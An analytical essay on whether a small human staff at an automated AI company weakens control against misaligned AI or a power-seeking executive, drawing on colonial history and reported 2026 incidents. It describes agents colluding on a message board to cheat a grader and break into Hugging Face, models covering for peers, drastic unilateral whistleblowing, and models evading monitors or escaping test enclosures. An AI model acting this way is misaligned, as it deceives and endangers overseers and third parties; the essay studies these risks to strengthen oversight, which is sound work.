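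The main fear about people inside an AI company is that an executive could give its models a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests. In 2025 this was thought to require so much technical work that someone would probably notice. An executive with automated researchers could have them do all of it and make each generation of models pass the loyalty to the next. Human engineers could have refused to prepare the training data, or asked why a training run was missing from the schedule.

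A fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project follows this reasoning closely. OpenBrain's chief executive wants such a loyalty but lacks the expertise to create it, and he is afraid to ask his engineers for something that might be treason. He instead asks a private copy of Agent-3 that never refuses and keeps no logs. He still needs a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams to grant him the remaining access. They could stop him, but they grant it because they believe his story that he is secretly investigating insider threats.

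The members of the project guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. They also note that an executive using loyal AI to seize power would look the same from the outside as a misaligned AI using the executive. An employee who questions an unexplained training run could therefore obstruct either plan without knowing which one it was.

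Davidson and his co-authors write about AI that surpasses top human experts and can replace nearly everyone. No AI company had such AI in 2026. Their argument still applies with less automation, though, because an executive needs only enough to do one secret project without the people who would object to it.

### How knowledge shrinks without a plot

Knowledge can also become concentrated even when nobody wants more power. A company automates a task because agents do it faster and more cheaply. It may, out of loyalty or caution, keep the people who used to do the task, but they attend fewer meetings about it and gradually stop following the details. After enough decisions like this, only a few executives and senior researchers understand the company's work as a whole.

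If each person who understands a dangerous plan has a 2% chance of exposing it, reducing their number from 200 to five cuts the chance that anyone exposes it from 98% to under 10%. This can happen even if the company silences no one and its total staff grows.

Outsiders also lose knowledge, because boards, auditors and journalists learn a great deal from employees. McCauley found out about the release in India because she happened to meet someone who knew about it. If agents carried out a release like that, kept the records and drafted the board's briefing, there might be no person who knew about it and could tell her.

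Automation could have the opposite effect for a while if it led the company to hire more people and assign some to scrutinise the agents. The extra staff would serve as witnesses only if they had access to the important work and could understand it.

### Workforces that went along

A large workforce is a less reliable check than this argument may suggest. Between 2011 and 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for their part in opening accounts without customers' permission. They had been under pressure to meet sales targets. Some employees complained internally, and the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the pressure in 2013, but regulators did not penalise the bank until 2016. Employees needed no expertise to see that the practice was wrong, but thousands still took part, and exposing it did not stop it quickly.

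Secrecy can leave even a huge staff with little to report. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what they were making. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did know, and he left in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but the project continued.

AI companies also keep a lot of information from their staff. Many OpenAI employees learned from the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that Altman hoped to raise trillions of dollars to make chips. Davidson and his co-authors expect companies to restrict employees' access to the most powerful models as those models become more dangerous. Companies have good reason to do this because anyone with access could be a spy, but it leaves fewer witnesses even where no job has been automated.

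Automation may remove less protection than the drop in headcount suggests. Replacing staff matters most where they understand the work and would object, as some safety researchers plainly would. The memo at OpenBrain forces a vote because one whistleblower had access to it and understood it.

### Whether AI systems would refuse or report

AI systems might partly replace the check that the lost employees provided. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with secret loyalties, and to alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup, which they call "AI whistleblowing". An AI workforce that did both reliably could be a stronger check than a human one, because every copy would refuse and none would depend on a salary.

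There is some evidence that models can behave this way. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in scenarios where users were doing something seriously wrong and the model's instructions encouraged it to take initiative. The model often acted drastically, such as by locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In the later simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a junior researcher disclose a misreported safety result. Both situations were artificial, and neither shows how often agents would refuse or report inside a real AI company. Other models in Lynch and colleagues' research falsified labels to protect a model that had refused orders, so an AI informant might report executives but cover for other AI systems.

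AI refusal is more promising against a power-hungry executive than against misaligned AI. If the agents obey the law, an executive has to get around them, perhaps by using a version that wasn't trained to refuse. If they are misaligned and share a goal, none of them has a reason to report the others. A company could use another developer's model to report on them, but it would have to give a rival's system access to its most secret work.

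False alarms would also be a problem. If 300,000 agents each did 100 tasks a day and wrongly reported one task in a million, people would receive 30 false reports a day. A staff of 300 could investigate those. But if the agents wrongly reported one task in ten thousand, there would be 3,000 false reports a day, and the company would probably stop reading them or train the agents to report less.

A former employee, even one who was dismissed, can still testify about what they know, as Campbell did more than a year after leaving OpenAI. An agent can't testify, and once the company shuts it down, investigators have only its logs, which they have to know are worth requesting.

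## Colonial administrations as a precedent

European empires are a precedent for a few hundred employees directing 300,000 agents, because they governed far more people than that with very few officials. The best-known examples are the Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that ran British India from 1858 to 1947, and the British administrators in tropical Africa, whom the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene called the "thin white line".

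### The headline figures and who they leave out

The Indian Civil Service never had more than 1,200 officers, who oversaw 250 districts, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. Times Higher Education's *Dances with wolves, rains and red tape* counts just over a thousand men for nearly 300 million people, or about 300,000 people per officer.

Richens (2009) used official staff lists to count colonial administrators in Africa in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*. His figures for about 1937 add up to 1,324 British administrators for 48.7 million people, or roughly one per 37,000. Such counts are easy to get wrong. Kirk-Greene counted 331 administrators in Nigeria in 1920, but Richens found 265 on the list. Many historians also repeated a figure of 316 administrators for the Belgian Congo, which left out the 412 European agents who worked under them. Including the agents changes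 the ratio from one official per 35,000 people to one per 15,000.

The headline ratios also leave out soldiers and police. Open's *The Un-Indian Civil Service* reports that 4,000 Britons worked in India's civil government in 1931 and another 60,000 served in the army and police. A minister told Parliament in 1930 that the army had 2.4 Indian soldiers for every British one (Hansard, 1930), which suggests roughly 140,000 Indian soldiers.

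| Who is counted | Number | People governed for each |
|---|---|---|
| India: Civil Service officers | About 1,000 | 300,000 |
| India: all Britons in civil government | 4,000 | 75,000 |
| India: the above, plus Britons in the army and police | 64,000 | 4,700 |
| India: the above, plus Indian soldiers | About 200,000 | 1,500 |
| Nigeria: British administrators | 353 | 56,000 |
| Nigeria: all Europeans in government jobs | 2,048 | 9,700 |

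Even the larger numbers leave out the Indian police and village headmen, and the African soldiers, interpreters and chiefs. Ewing describes "a vast army of subordinate clerks and provincial staff" beneath the Indian Civil Service, so its thousand officers were the top layer of a government made up mostly of Indians.

### How so few people could govern

Officers rarely needed many soldiers nearby, because people knew the government could send some. The National Archives' *UK Government* explains that local elites did much of the daily governing, with an implicit threat of military intervention if there was trouble.

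Historians disagree about what mattered most besides force. Kirk-Greene stressed the administrators' own confidence and competence. Ronald Robinson argued in the 1970s that empires depended on local collaborators to begin and to last, and that the collaborators' choices helped to end them. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues build on Robinson's theory in *Cooperation and Empire*, but object that "collaborator" can make people sound like traitors to nations that did not yet exist. They also point out that colonial governments usually turned to violence when cooperation failed, so a chief who cooperated may have had little choice.

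Robinson's view fits the African figures better. Around 1937, Niger had six French administrators for 1.2 million people. Six people could not have collected taxes and settled disputes across a territory of that size, however confident they were.

The usual solution was indirect rule, in which officials governed through existing chiefs, courts and customs. Where there was no chief, they appointed one. The British made this an official doctrine, but Richens argues that French and Belgian officials did much the same in practice.

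Indirect rule also helped keep the governed divided. People who wanted power or land had to compete for it through the chiefs, so they often fought one another instead of the colonial government. One official in Ghana reported in 1930 that any disturbances were always "faction fights".

Colonial administrations could manage with few officials partly because they attempted little. Most colonial governments could do little beyond maintaining law and order, according to Times Higher Education's *Masters of all they surveyed?*. A district officer might consider a year successful if people paid their taxes and nobody rioted. The staff of an AI company want original research from their agents and need to know that it is safe, and a year without visible trouble would be very weak evidence of that safety.

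### Clerks, spies and invented traditions

The British needed information to govern India, and they got most of it from Indians. The historian C. A. Bayly showed how they recruited networks of Indian spies and often misinterpreted what the spies told them. The East India Company, a trading company, governed much of India until 1858. According to Roque's (2016) review of Bayly's book *Empire and Information*, the Company took over the runners, spies and scribes who had served Indian rulers, which helped it conquer the northern plains. It did much worse in Nepal and Burma, where it could not use the local networks.

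Earlier Indian rulers had learned about their subjects partly through marriage and shared worship. The British lacked these ties and had few settlers to ask, so they relied on paid informants, as Times Higher Education's *All ears to the ground* describes. Colonial officials in Africa also needed interpreters, clerks and policemen to communicate with the people they governed.

Suppose a magistrate has to decide who owns a field. One clerk translates the deeds, another finds the earlier judgments, and a village headman explains the local custom. Only the magistrate has the right to decide, but any of the other three can determine the outcome by leaving something out. Staff who rely on AI-written summaries would be in much the same position as the magistrate.

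Officials in Africa had this problem with custom. They wanted to govern according to tradition, but had to ask what it was from people who stood to gain from the answer. One official in Ghana complained that few people knew much about ancient tradition, while "the manufacture of new ones" had become a rural industry. Once officials had accepted custom as the basis of their authority, they also found it hard to overrule. For example, they largely failed to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land.

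Ignorance could make the British too fearful as well as too trusting. Officials who knew little about a place sometimes became convinced that it was full of secret criminals or fanatics. Bayly called these episodes "information panics". Staff at an AI developer who understood little of their agents' work might similarly shut down a harmless system and keep a dangerous one.

### The rebellion of 1857

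In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal Army turned on its British officers. According to the National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?*, the army had 135,000 Indian soldiers and 24,000 Europeans. India as a whole had only 35,000 British soldiers. The Company had reduced the number of British regiments to save money and to free men for the Crimean War.

The British had more than two months of warning before the main revolt. Rumours had spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would offend Hindus and Muslims. The timeline in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) begins with a regiment that mutinied at Berhampore on February 26. On March 29 a soldier named Mangal Pandey attacked his officers at Barrackpore, and his comrades refused to restrain him. The British disbanded the Berhampore regiment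 and later Pandey's. Many other soldiers thought it too harsh to punish Pandey's whole regiment for the actions of a few men. Another regiment mutinied at Lucknow on May 2. The main revolt began at Meerut on May 10, and the rebels took Delhi the next day.

Many British officers were poorly placed to understand these warnings. By the 1850s fewer of them bothered to learn their soldiers' languages, David writes, and most wanted jobs away from their regiments. Some refused to believe, until it was too late, that their own men would rebel. On May 25, two weeks after Delhi fell, a senior official in Calcutta wrote that "everything is quiet within six hundred miles of the capital", as Kaye and Malleson's *History of the Indian Mutiny* records. Within another two weeks, soldiers had mutinied at Benares and Allahabad, both less than 600 miles from Calcutta.

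The revolt spread quickly, partly because the soldiers had much in common. Many were high-caste Hindus from the same part of northern India, which gave them what the encyclopedia article *Indian Army* calls "a sense of fraternity". They also shared complaints about pay and promotion. David argues that these complaints mattered more than religion, and that conspirators used the cartridges as a pretext. Other historians think the soldiers' fear for their religion was the main cause. In David's account, many of the conspirators were Indian officers, who ranked just below the British and hoped for better careers under Indian rulers. These officers had the soldiers' trust and knew how to run a regiment, so the mutineers could often keep their units together without the British.

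David estimates that about 55% of the roughly 66,000 Indian soldiers in the regular Bengal infantry mutinied. The British disarmed another third, often before they could rebel, and fewer than one in ten stayed loyal.

The revolt failed mainly because it did not spread much beyond the Bengal Army. The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed out of it, and Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas fought for the British. The rebels also disagreed about who should rule, since most of the soldiers wanted to restore the Mughal emperor, while people in Oudh wanted their own ruler back. The British could also call for help by telegraph, though reinforcements took months to arrive.

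During the Indian rebellion of 1857, about 12,700 Indian soldiers in the Punjab Irregular Force stayed loyal to the British and hardly any mutinied, while in the Oudh Irregular Force about 8,900 mutinied and 21 stayed loyal. Both forces had British commanders, so British command alone can't explain the difference. The East India Company had deposed Oudh's ruler only the year before, whereas many Punjabis feared a return to Mughal rule. The British survived partly because some of their soldiers had their own reasons to oppose the rebels.

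The British then reduced their reliance on Indian soldiers. In 1859 they set a target of one British soldier for every two Indians in the Bengal Army, compared with one European for nearly six Indians before the revolt.

### When local rulers changed sides

The Aztec empire fell after many of the local rulers it depended on stopped cooperating. The Aztecs had left most conquered rulers in place and demanded tribute, so they didn't have to govern every town directly. After the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs' old enemies in Tlaxcala joined him, followed by many subject towns. By the final siege of the capital in 1521, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies.

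Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, treats the empire's collapse as a case of defection, but warns that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war. Those writers had reason to exaggerate how much the Aztecs' subjects hated their rulers. Smallpox also killed a large part of the capital's population before the siege, so defection was only one cause of the collapse, though Cortés would have had almost no army without it.

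In India, by contrast, the British left in 1947 because they could no longer govern against so much political opposition, even though most of their soldiers still obeyed them. Thousands of Indian soldiers whom the Japanese had captured in the Second World War joined an army that fought against the British, but David quotes another historian's judgment that the Indian Army as a whole remained loyal.

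### Who resembles whom

If an AI company's staff are like the colonial officers in India, its agents are more like the clerks and soldiers than the people the officers governed. The agents would do most of the company's work, whereas most Indians were farmers who did not work for the government. The number of agents per employee should therefore not be compared with the figure of 300,000 people per officer.

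Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, has made the opposite comparison, with AI as the small group of conquerors. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, his essay for AI Impacts, argues that an AI could take over the world without being more powerful than everyone else combined. Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each started with a few hundred Spaniards and overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, respectively. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo credits their success largely to better technology and strategy, including skill at finding local allies.

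Critics reply that disease was responsible for much of the conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help Afonso, which is a good reply for the Indian Ocean but leaves open how much it helped Cortés and Pizarro. He also chose three conquests that succeeded, so they show that a small group can sometimes win but not how often. He admitted that he was not a historian and that the cases did not prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and his overall opinion hadn't changed.

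If AI systems are the conquerors, the company's staff are the local allies who give them access and carry out their plans. Some might do this reluctantly. Bührer and colleagues describe Ghulam Husain Khan, an official from a family that had long served Indian rulers. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s even though he thought they were draining Bengal's wealth and would never understand how to govern it. An AI researcher who distrusts the agents but keeps approving their work would be in a similar position.

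The staff could also start out in charge of the AIs and come to depend on them. In the late eighteenth century, the Nizam, ruler of the Indian state of Hyderabad, treated the first British representatives as possible clients because he wanted British troops against his Indian rivals. Later Nizams came to depend on those troops, and Hyderabad became a protected state under British supremacy without being conquered. This may be the closest colonial parallel to an AI company losing control, because the Nizam invited the British in to do a job he needed done.

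### Where the comparison breaks down

Neither version of the comparison fits an AI company closely:

| | Colonial government | Heavily automated AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The 1857 mutinies spread over several months | Agents could coordinate within minutes |
| Copying | It took years to raise and train a regiment | The company can start or delete thousands of copies in a day |
| Variety | Soldiers and rulers had different homes, religions and aims | Copies of one model may share the same aims |
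| Training | Subordinates grew up with loyalties that the officers had not chosen | The company trains its models and can test them, though it can't set their goals directly |
| Moral position | Foreigners ruled people who had a right to govern themselves | The company built its systems to do a job |

Some of these differences favour the company. It can put a model through a thousand invented situations to see when it would mutiny, or go back to an earlier version of it, neither of which a British colonel could do with a soldier. But speed probably favours the agents. The British lost Delhi in a day but had months to bring in troops, while a company might lose control of its computers before its leaders had met to discuss the first warning.

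The moral difference affects both how well the history fits and what people should learn from it. Words such as "loyal" and "mutiny" reflect the British point of view, and many of the people who resisted colonial rule were defending their freedom. The methods that kept the British in power are therefore not a model of good government. People also disagree about whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Colonial history can't settle that, because the fact that it was wrong to treat conquered people as tools doesn't show whether AI systems are more than tools.

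Colonial history shows that headcount alone is a poor guide to control, though it can't be used to estimate the probability that AI systems would take over a company. The Indian Civil Service lasted nearly ninety years with one officer for every 300,000 people. The Bengal Army had more than one European for every six Indian soldiers, yet most of its regular infantry had mutinied or lost its weapons within about five months. A company with 300 employees and 300,000 agents would have a thousand agents per employee, but that ratio is weak evidence of whether the employees could stay in charge.

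If most of their agents stopped cooperating, the staff would need something to fall back on. During the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the British still had Punjabi regiments that wanted the rebels to lose. A company that used copies of a single model for all its work would have no such fallback unless it had kept older models or another developer's systems ready to take over.

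## Whether the thin human layer is the decisive weakness

If its agents turned against it, a company with no other systems to fall back on would be in trouble whether it employed 300 people or 3,000. That casts some doubt on the claim that a small staff is the main weakness through which misaligned AI could take over. The claim is easier to judge as an argument in steps:

1. AI systems do nearly all of the company's research and engineering.
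2. The few remaining staff can't check this work themselves, so they depend on AI systems to tell them about it.
3. The AI systems are misaligned and share a goal that control of the company would serve.
4. They are capable enough to pursue that goal without giving themselves away.
5. Nothing else, such as security controls or outside inspectors, would stop them.
6. So a misaligned system could take over the company without being stopped.

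The argument depends most on the premise that the AI systems are misaligned. Without it, the company just relies heavily on its AI, which may be unwise but doesn't lead to an AI takeover. Misaligned AI could also take over in ways that don't require a small staff, such as escaping to other computers. The premise of misalignment is also very uncertain. Agents have done things their developers plainly didn't want, but in the best-documented case of 2026 they were trying to cheat on a test, not to control the company.

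### When the number of people matters

No company could hire enough people to read everything its agents write, so a thick human layer would have to mean several thousand people who together understand the important parts of the work, can see the original records and can refuse to cooperate.

| | Thin human layer | Thick human layer |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | The company probably keeps control, but is slow to find honest mistakes and has few people to obstruct a reckless executive | Staff find more mistakes and can refuse dangerous orders, at some cost in speed |
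| Misaligned AI | Control depends on monitors, security and outsiders | Staff may notice and stop the AI, if it can't yet outmanoeuvre them |

The number of people is most likely to decide the outcome when the AI is misaligned, and then only if its ability falls in a middle range. A staff of 300 would notice the misalignment of a clumsy system, while even 3,000 people might miss it in a system far beyond human understanding. Between those extremes, a larger staff is more likely to include someone who sees the problem and can act on it.

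If the AI is aligned, extra staff have no AI takeover to prevent, although they can still catch errors and resist bad leaders. But the staff don't know for certain whether it is aligned. Employing people who understand the work is therefore partly insurance, which costs money every year and may never be needed.

A real AI workforce might also mix cooperative and uncooperative AI. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, models a contest between the two. People and cooperative AI produce more cooperative AI, along with some uncooperative AI by accident, and improve the tools for detecting bad behaviour. Uncooperative AI produces more of itself and gets better at hiding. With the group's best-guess settings, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to those settings lead to a full takeover.

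That 25% is a share of the work, not the probability of a takeover, and EleutherAI says it is very uncertain about several of the model's settings. In the model, humans start as a large part of the workforce and become less important over time. This suggests that people could do the most good early, by building better detection tools while they still do much of the work. EleutherAI thinks the most important open question is what will happen once uncooperative models no longer need human help to keep going.

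### Other candidates for the main weakness

Failed alignment, unreliable AI monitors, competitive haste, poor security and a lack of outside oversight could each be a more serious weakness than a small staff. Failed alignment creates the danger of a takeover. Monitors, security, outside oversight and human staff are barriers against it, and haste gives a company a reason to neglect them all.

Failed alignment is the strongest candidate for the decisive weakness because it can also weaken the barriers. A company whose staff can't keep up needs AI to monitor its AI, and Lermen points out that this requires a reliable, aligned overseer, which alignment research is still trying to produce. Even when staff receive a correct alarm, they may not know how to fix the model that caused it.

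Extra staff help only if they can learn something the monitors don't report. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's AI is misaligned and tries to take over, and its monitors would miss half of such attempts. If the staff know only what the monitors report, they can't stop an attempt the monitors miss, so the chance of a takeover is 5% whether the company has 300 employees or 3,000. If the staff have their own ways of finding out and catch 40% of what the monitors miss, the chance falls to 3%. Halving either the share of attempts the monitors miss or the chance of misalignment would do slightly better, reducing it from 5% to 2.5%.

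### Who noticed the agents in the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best available test of the argument, though OpenAI was far from fully automated at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had received impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to fool the program they thought would grade them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

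People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incidents still didn't know how much this mattered in early July |
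| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking the test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | An internal service had failed, and staff found unauthorised changes to it | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in, which had taken place from July 11 to 13 | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
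| July 19 | A security tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 and began to contain it |

OpenAI's staff first saw some of this behaviour 55 days before the company began to contain it. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, they looked at the relevant activity, understood roughly what it was and let it continue. More people in the same jobs would probably have made the same decision, but someone who knew about the May sighting and had the authority to stop the test might have decided differently. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

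The case for more people is stronger for the investigation. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. If the records averaged two million tokens, one person reading full-time would need more than 60 years to finish them. A thousand people could do it in just over three weeks, although METR found that short passages made little sense without a lot of context.

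The investigators instead used about $400,000 worth of analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR admits of its analysis agents that "we had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent". GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation, since it had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

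### What would have helped more than extra staff

The incident provides evidence for most of the rival weaknesses. Alignment had failed in an ordinary way, since OpenAI found that training had rewarded its models for cheating and for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. The test made this worse because no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these.

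Security was also weak. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login to the internal service, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. The test also ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In early experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from those products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Hiring more staff would probably not have had as large an effect.

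There is less evidence about haste. OpenAI resumed testing one day after it finished rebuilding the damaged service, but its report doesn't attribute this to competition.

Outside oversight was weak because OpenAI controlled much of it. The company chose the dates that METR would study and could remove non-public information from its report. METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators write that they knew while drafting that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

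A similar failure at a government body also counts against blaming a small staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which isn't an automated AI developer, reported in August 2026 that its agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes fixes that have little to do with headcount. The institute restricted its agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them.

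None of this shows how OpenAI's staff would have fared against a system that was hiding from them. The Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. At least 96 of the records contained false outputs planted by agents, but those were obvious small tests, and where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the grading program. Rein (2026) judges in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do from human reviewers. A system that hid its actions well would give the staff fewer alerts to assess.

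### Whether AI monitors can make up for missing people

One objection is that AI can add to the oversight the few remaining staff provide. A monitor is a model that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. A company can run one for every agent, and monitors don't get tired. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as already the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies.

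Monitors can be fast. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Better monitoring would have saved little time there, because most of the delay came after the review began.

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents wrote very openly about their cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI is judging the system against an attack it already understands, and an alarm would have helped only if the response had been better than the one on June 27.

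The main weakness of monitors is that they may share the flaws of the agents they watch. As monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor built from the same model as the agent might overlook the same things or sympathise with it, much as METR's analysis agents did.

Outside tests have found gaps at two leading companies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026). A similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR (2026) described in March, also found weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's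 risk report.

Monitors may also lose one of their best sources of evidence. Many of them read a model's written reasoning, but research reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) suggests that monitoring can fail when this reasoning is the main clue. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

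One of those properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) summarises the institute's results. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models do it on their own.

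AISI also tested whether models could get past a monitor with access only to their actions. In the weakest of its simulated enclosures, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

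So a company can't count on written reasoning to make up for a lack of people who understand the work. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring methods are "poorly understood".

### Power, money and spies

However few people work at the company, people still control the electricity, the chips and the bank accounts. In July this control worked once OpenAI used it. By July 23 the company had shut down the known work involving the models mainly responsible, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main one. Hugging Face had already cut off the agents' access to its systems.

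But OpenAI had the same switches during the 55 days in which the problem grew. People's control over computers protects them only if someone sees a reason to use it before the system can run elsewhere. Money is a slower control. A board could refuse to pay for more chips, but it would have little reason to do so while the agents were making good products and the reports looked fine. A misaligned system could also make itself disruptive to switch off, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* by running much of OpenBrain's daily business.

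A small staff has an advantage against spies. Suppose each employee with access to a company's secrets has a one in a thousand chance of selling them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 95% with 3,000 such employees and 26% with 300. A company worried mainly about theft might therefore prefer the smaller staff.

Replacing people with agents doesn't remove the problem of untrustworthy insiders. Agents that work on a company's models also have access to its secrets, and other agents can recruit them. METR looked at 533 agents that were already on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 90% quickly joined in without needing a bribe. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. A company could also protect its secrets without losing witnesses by limiting who can copy its models while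 still letting many people inspect the work.

### If automation stays partial for years

The argument depends on AI systems doing nearly all the work, which may not happen soon. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued this in a keynote published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it and delivering it. Delivery includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He argues that only the writing, which was originally perhaps a third of the work, has become much faster.

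Narayanan also doubts that agents are reliable enough to work alone. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving the same result each time and failing in ways people can repair, improved by only five or ten percentage points. He expects people to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He adds that a company that announces recursive self-improvement might mean only that an AI tried many small adjustments and kept the ones that worked.

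The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, suggests the opposite, as does its estimate that AI already makes overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast. If writing code were a third of the work and AI had only made that part instant, the work as a whole would be only 1.5 times as fast, so AI seems to help with more than writing code. The comparison is loose because Narayanan's figure of a third is for ordinary software engineering and the 1.7 estimate is uncertain.

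Narayanan's strongest point is that AI improves fastest at tasks a computer can check. Much capability research consists of such tasks, so AI developers may automate sooner than the banks and law firms he also discusses. His crane operator, like anyone watching, can see whether the crane has put its load in the right place, but an AI company's staff may not be able to judge their systems' work so easily.

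If Narayanan is right, the thin human layer is a smaller danger for now, because people who still decide what to build and answer for the result are hard to bypass. But a company can lose track of its agents without being fully automated. OpenAI's staff were still setting priorities and correcting their agents' work in the summer of 2026, yet the attack on Hugging Face went on for three days without anyone at the company knowing.

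## Testing whether staff understand what they approve

OpenAI found out how little it knew about its agents' activities only after the agents had attacked another company. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to help AI companies discover such gaps sooner. Outside experts would choose a piece of research or engineering, much of which agents may have done, and question the people responsible for it. If those people couldn't explain the work, the company would have to hold back anything that depends on it until they could.

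### From selection to appeal

The auditors are experts in the field who first learn the company's systems, as a new engineer would. They then choose work to audit, such as a new dataset, a change to how the company trains its models, or an experiment and the conclusions staff drew from it. They choose some because it is important or unfamiliar, and some because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its reviewers write fewer comments. Ideally they also choose some at random, so they can tell whether understanding is improving or declining across the company.

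The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the code, results and records of past decisions, and draw up questions. At this stage they can drop a piece of work that looks low-risk or well understood, unless they picked it at random. Once they tell the team, the meeting has to take place before anyone has time to fill gaps in their knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues do not say how many days the team should get. If the team misses the deadline, the company has to treat the work as a failure until the meeting happens.

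The meeting resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis and might last 90 minutes. The team's organisation chooses who attends, but the auditors can insist on anyone who did a significant part of the work. Staff may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or suggest an answer. They have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone in the room can answer on each important point.

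How much the team has to know depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team did the work | A thorough explanation, including the reasons for the main choices and how the work could fail |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | Knowledge of the results, where they came from and any anomalies |
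| Limited | The inner workings of a trained model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry in general knows |

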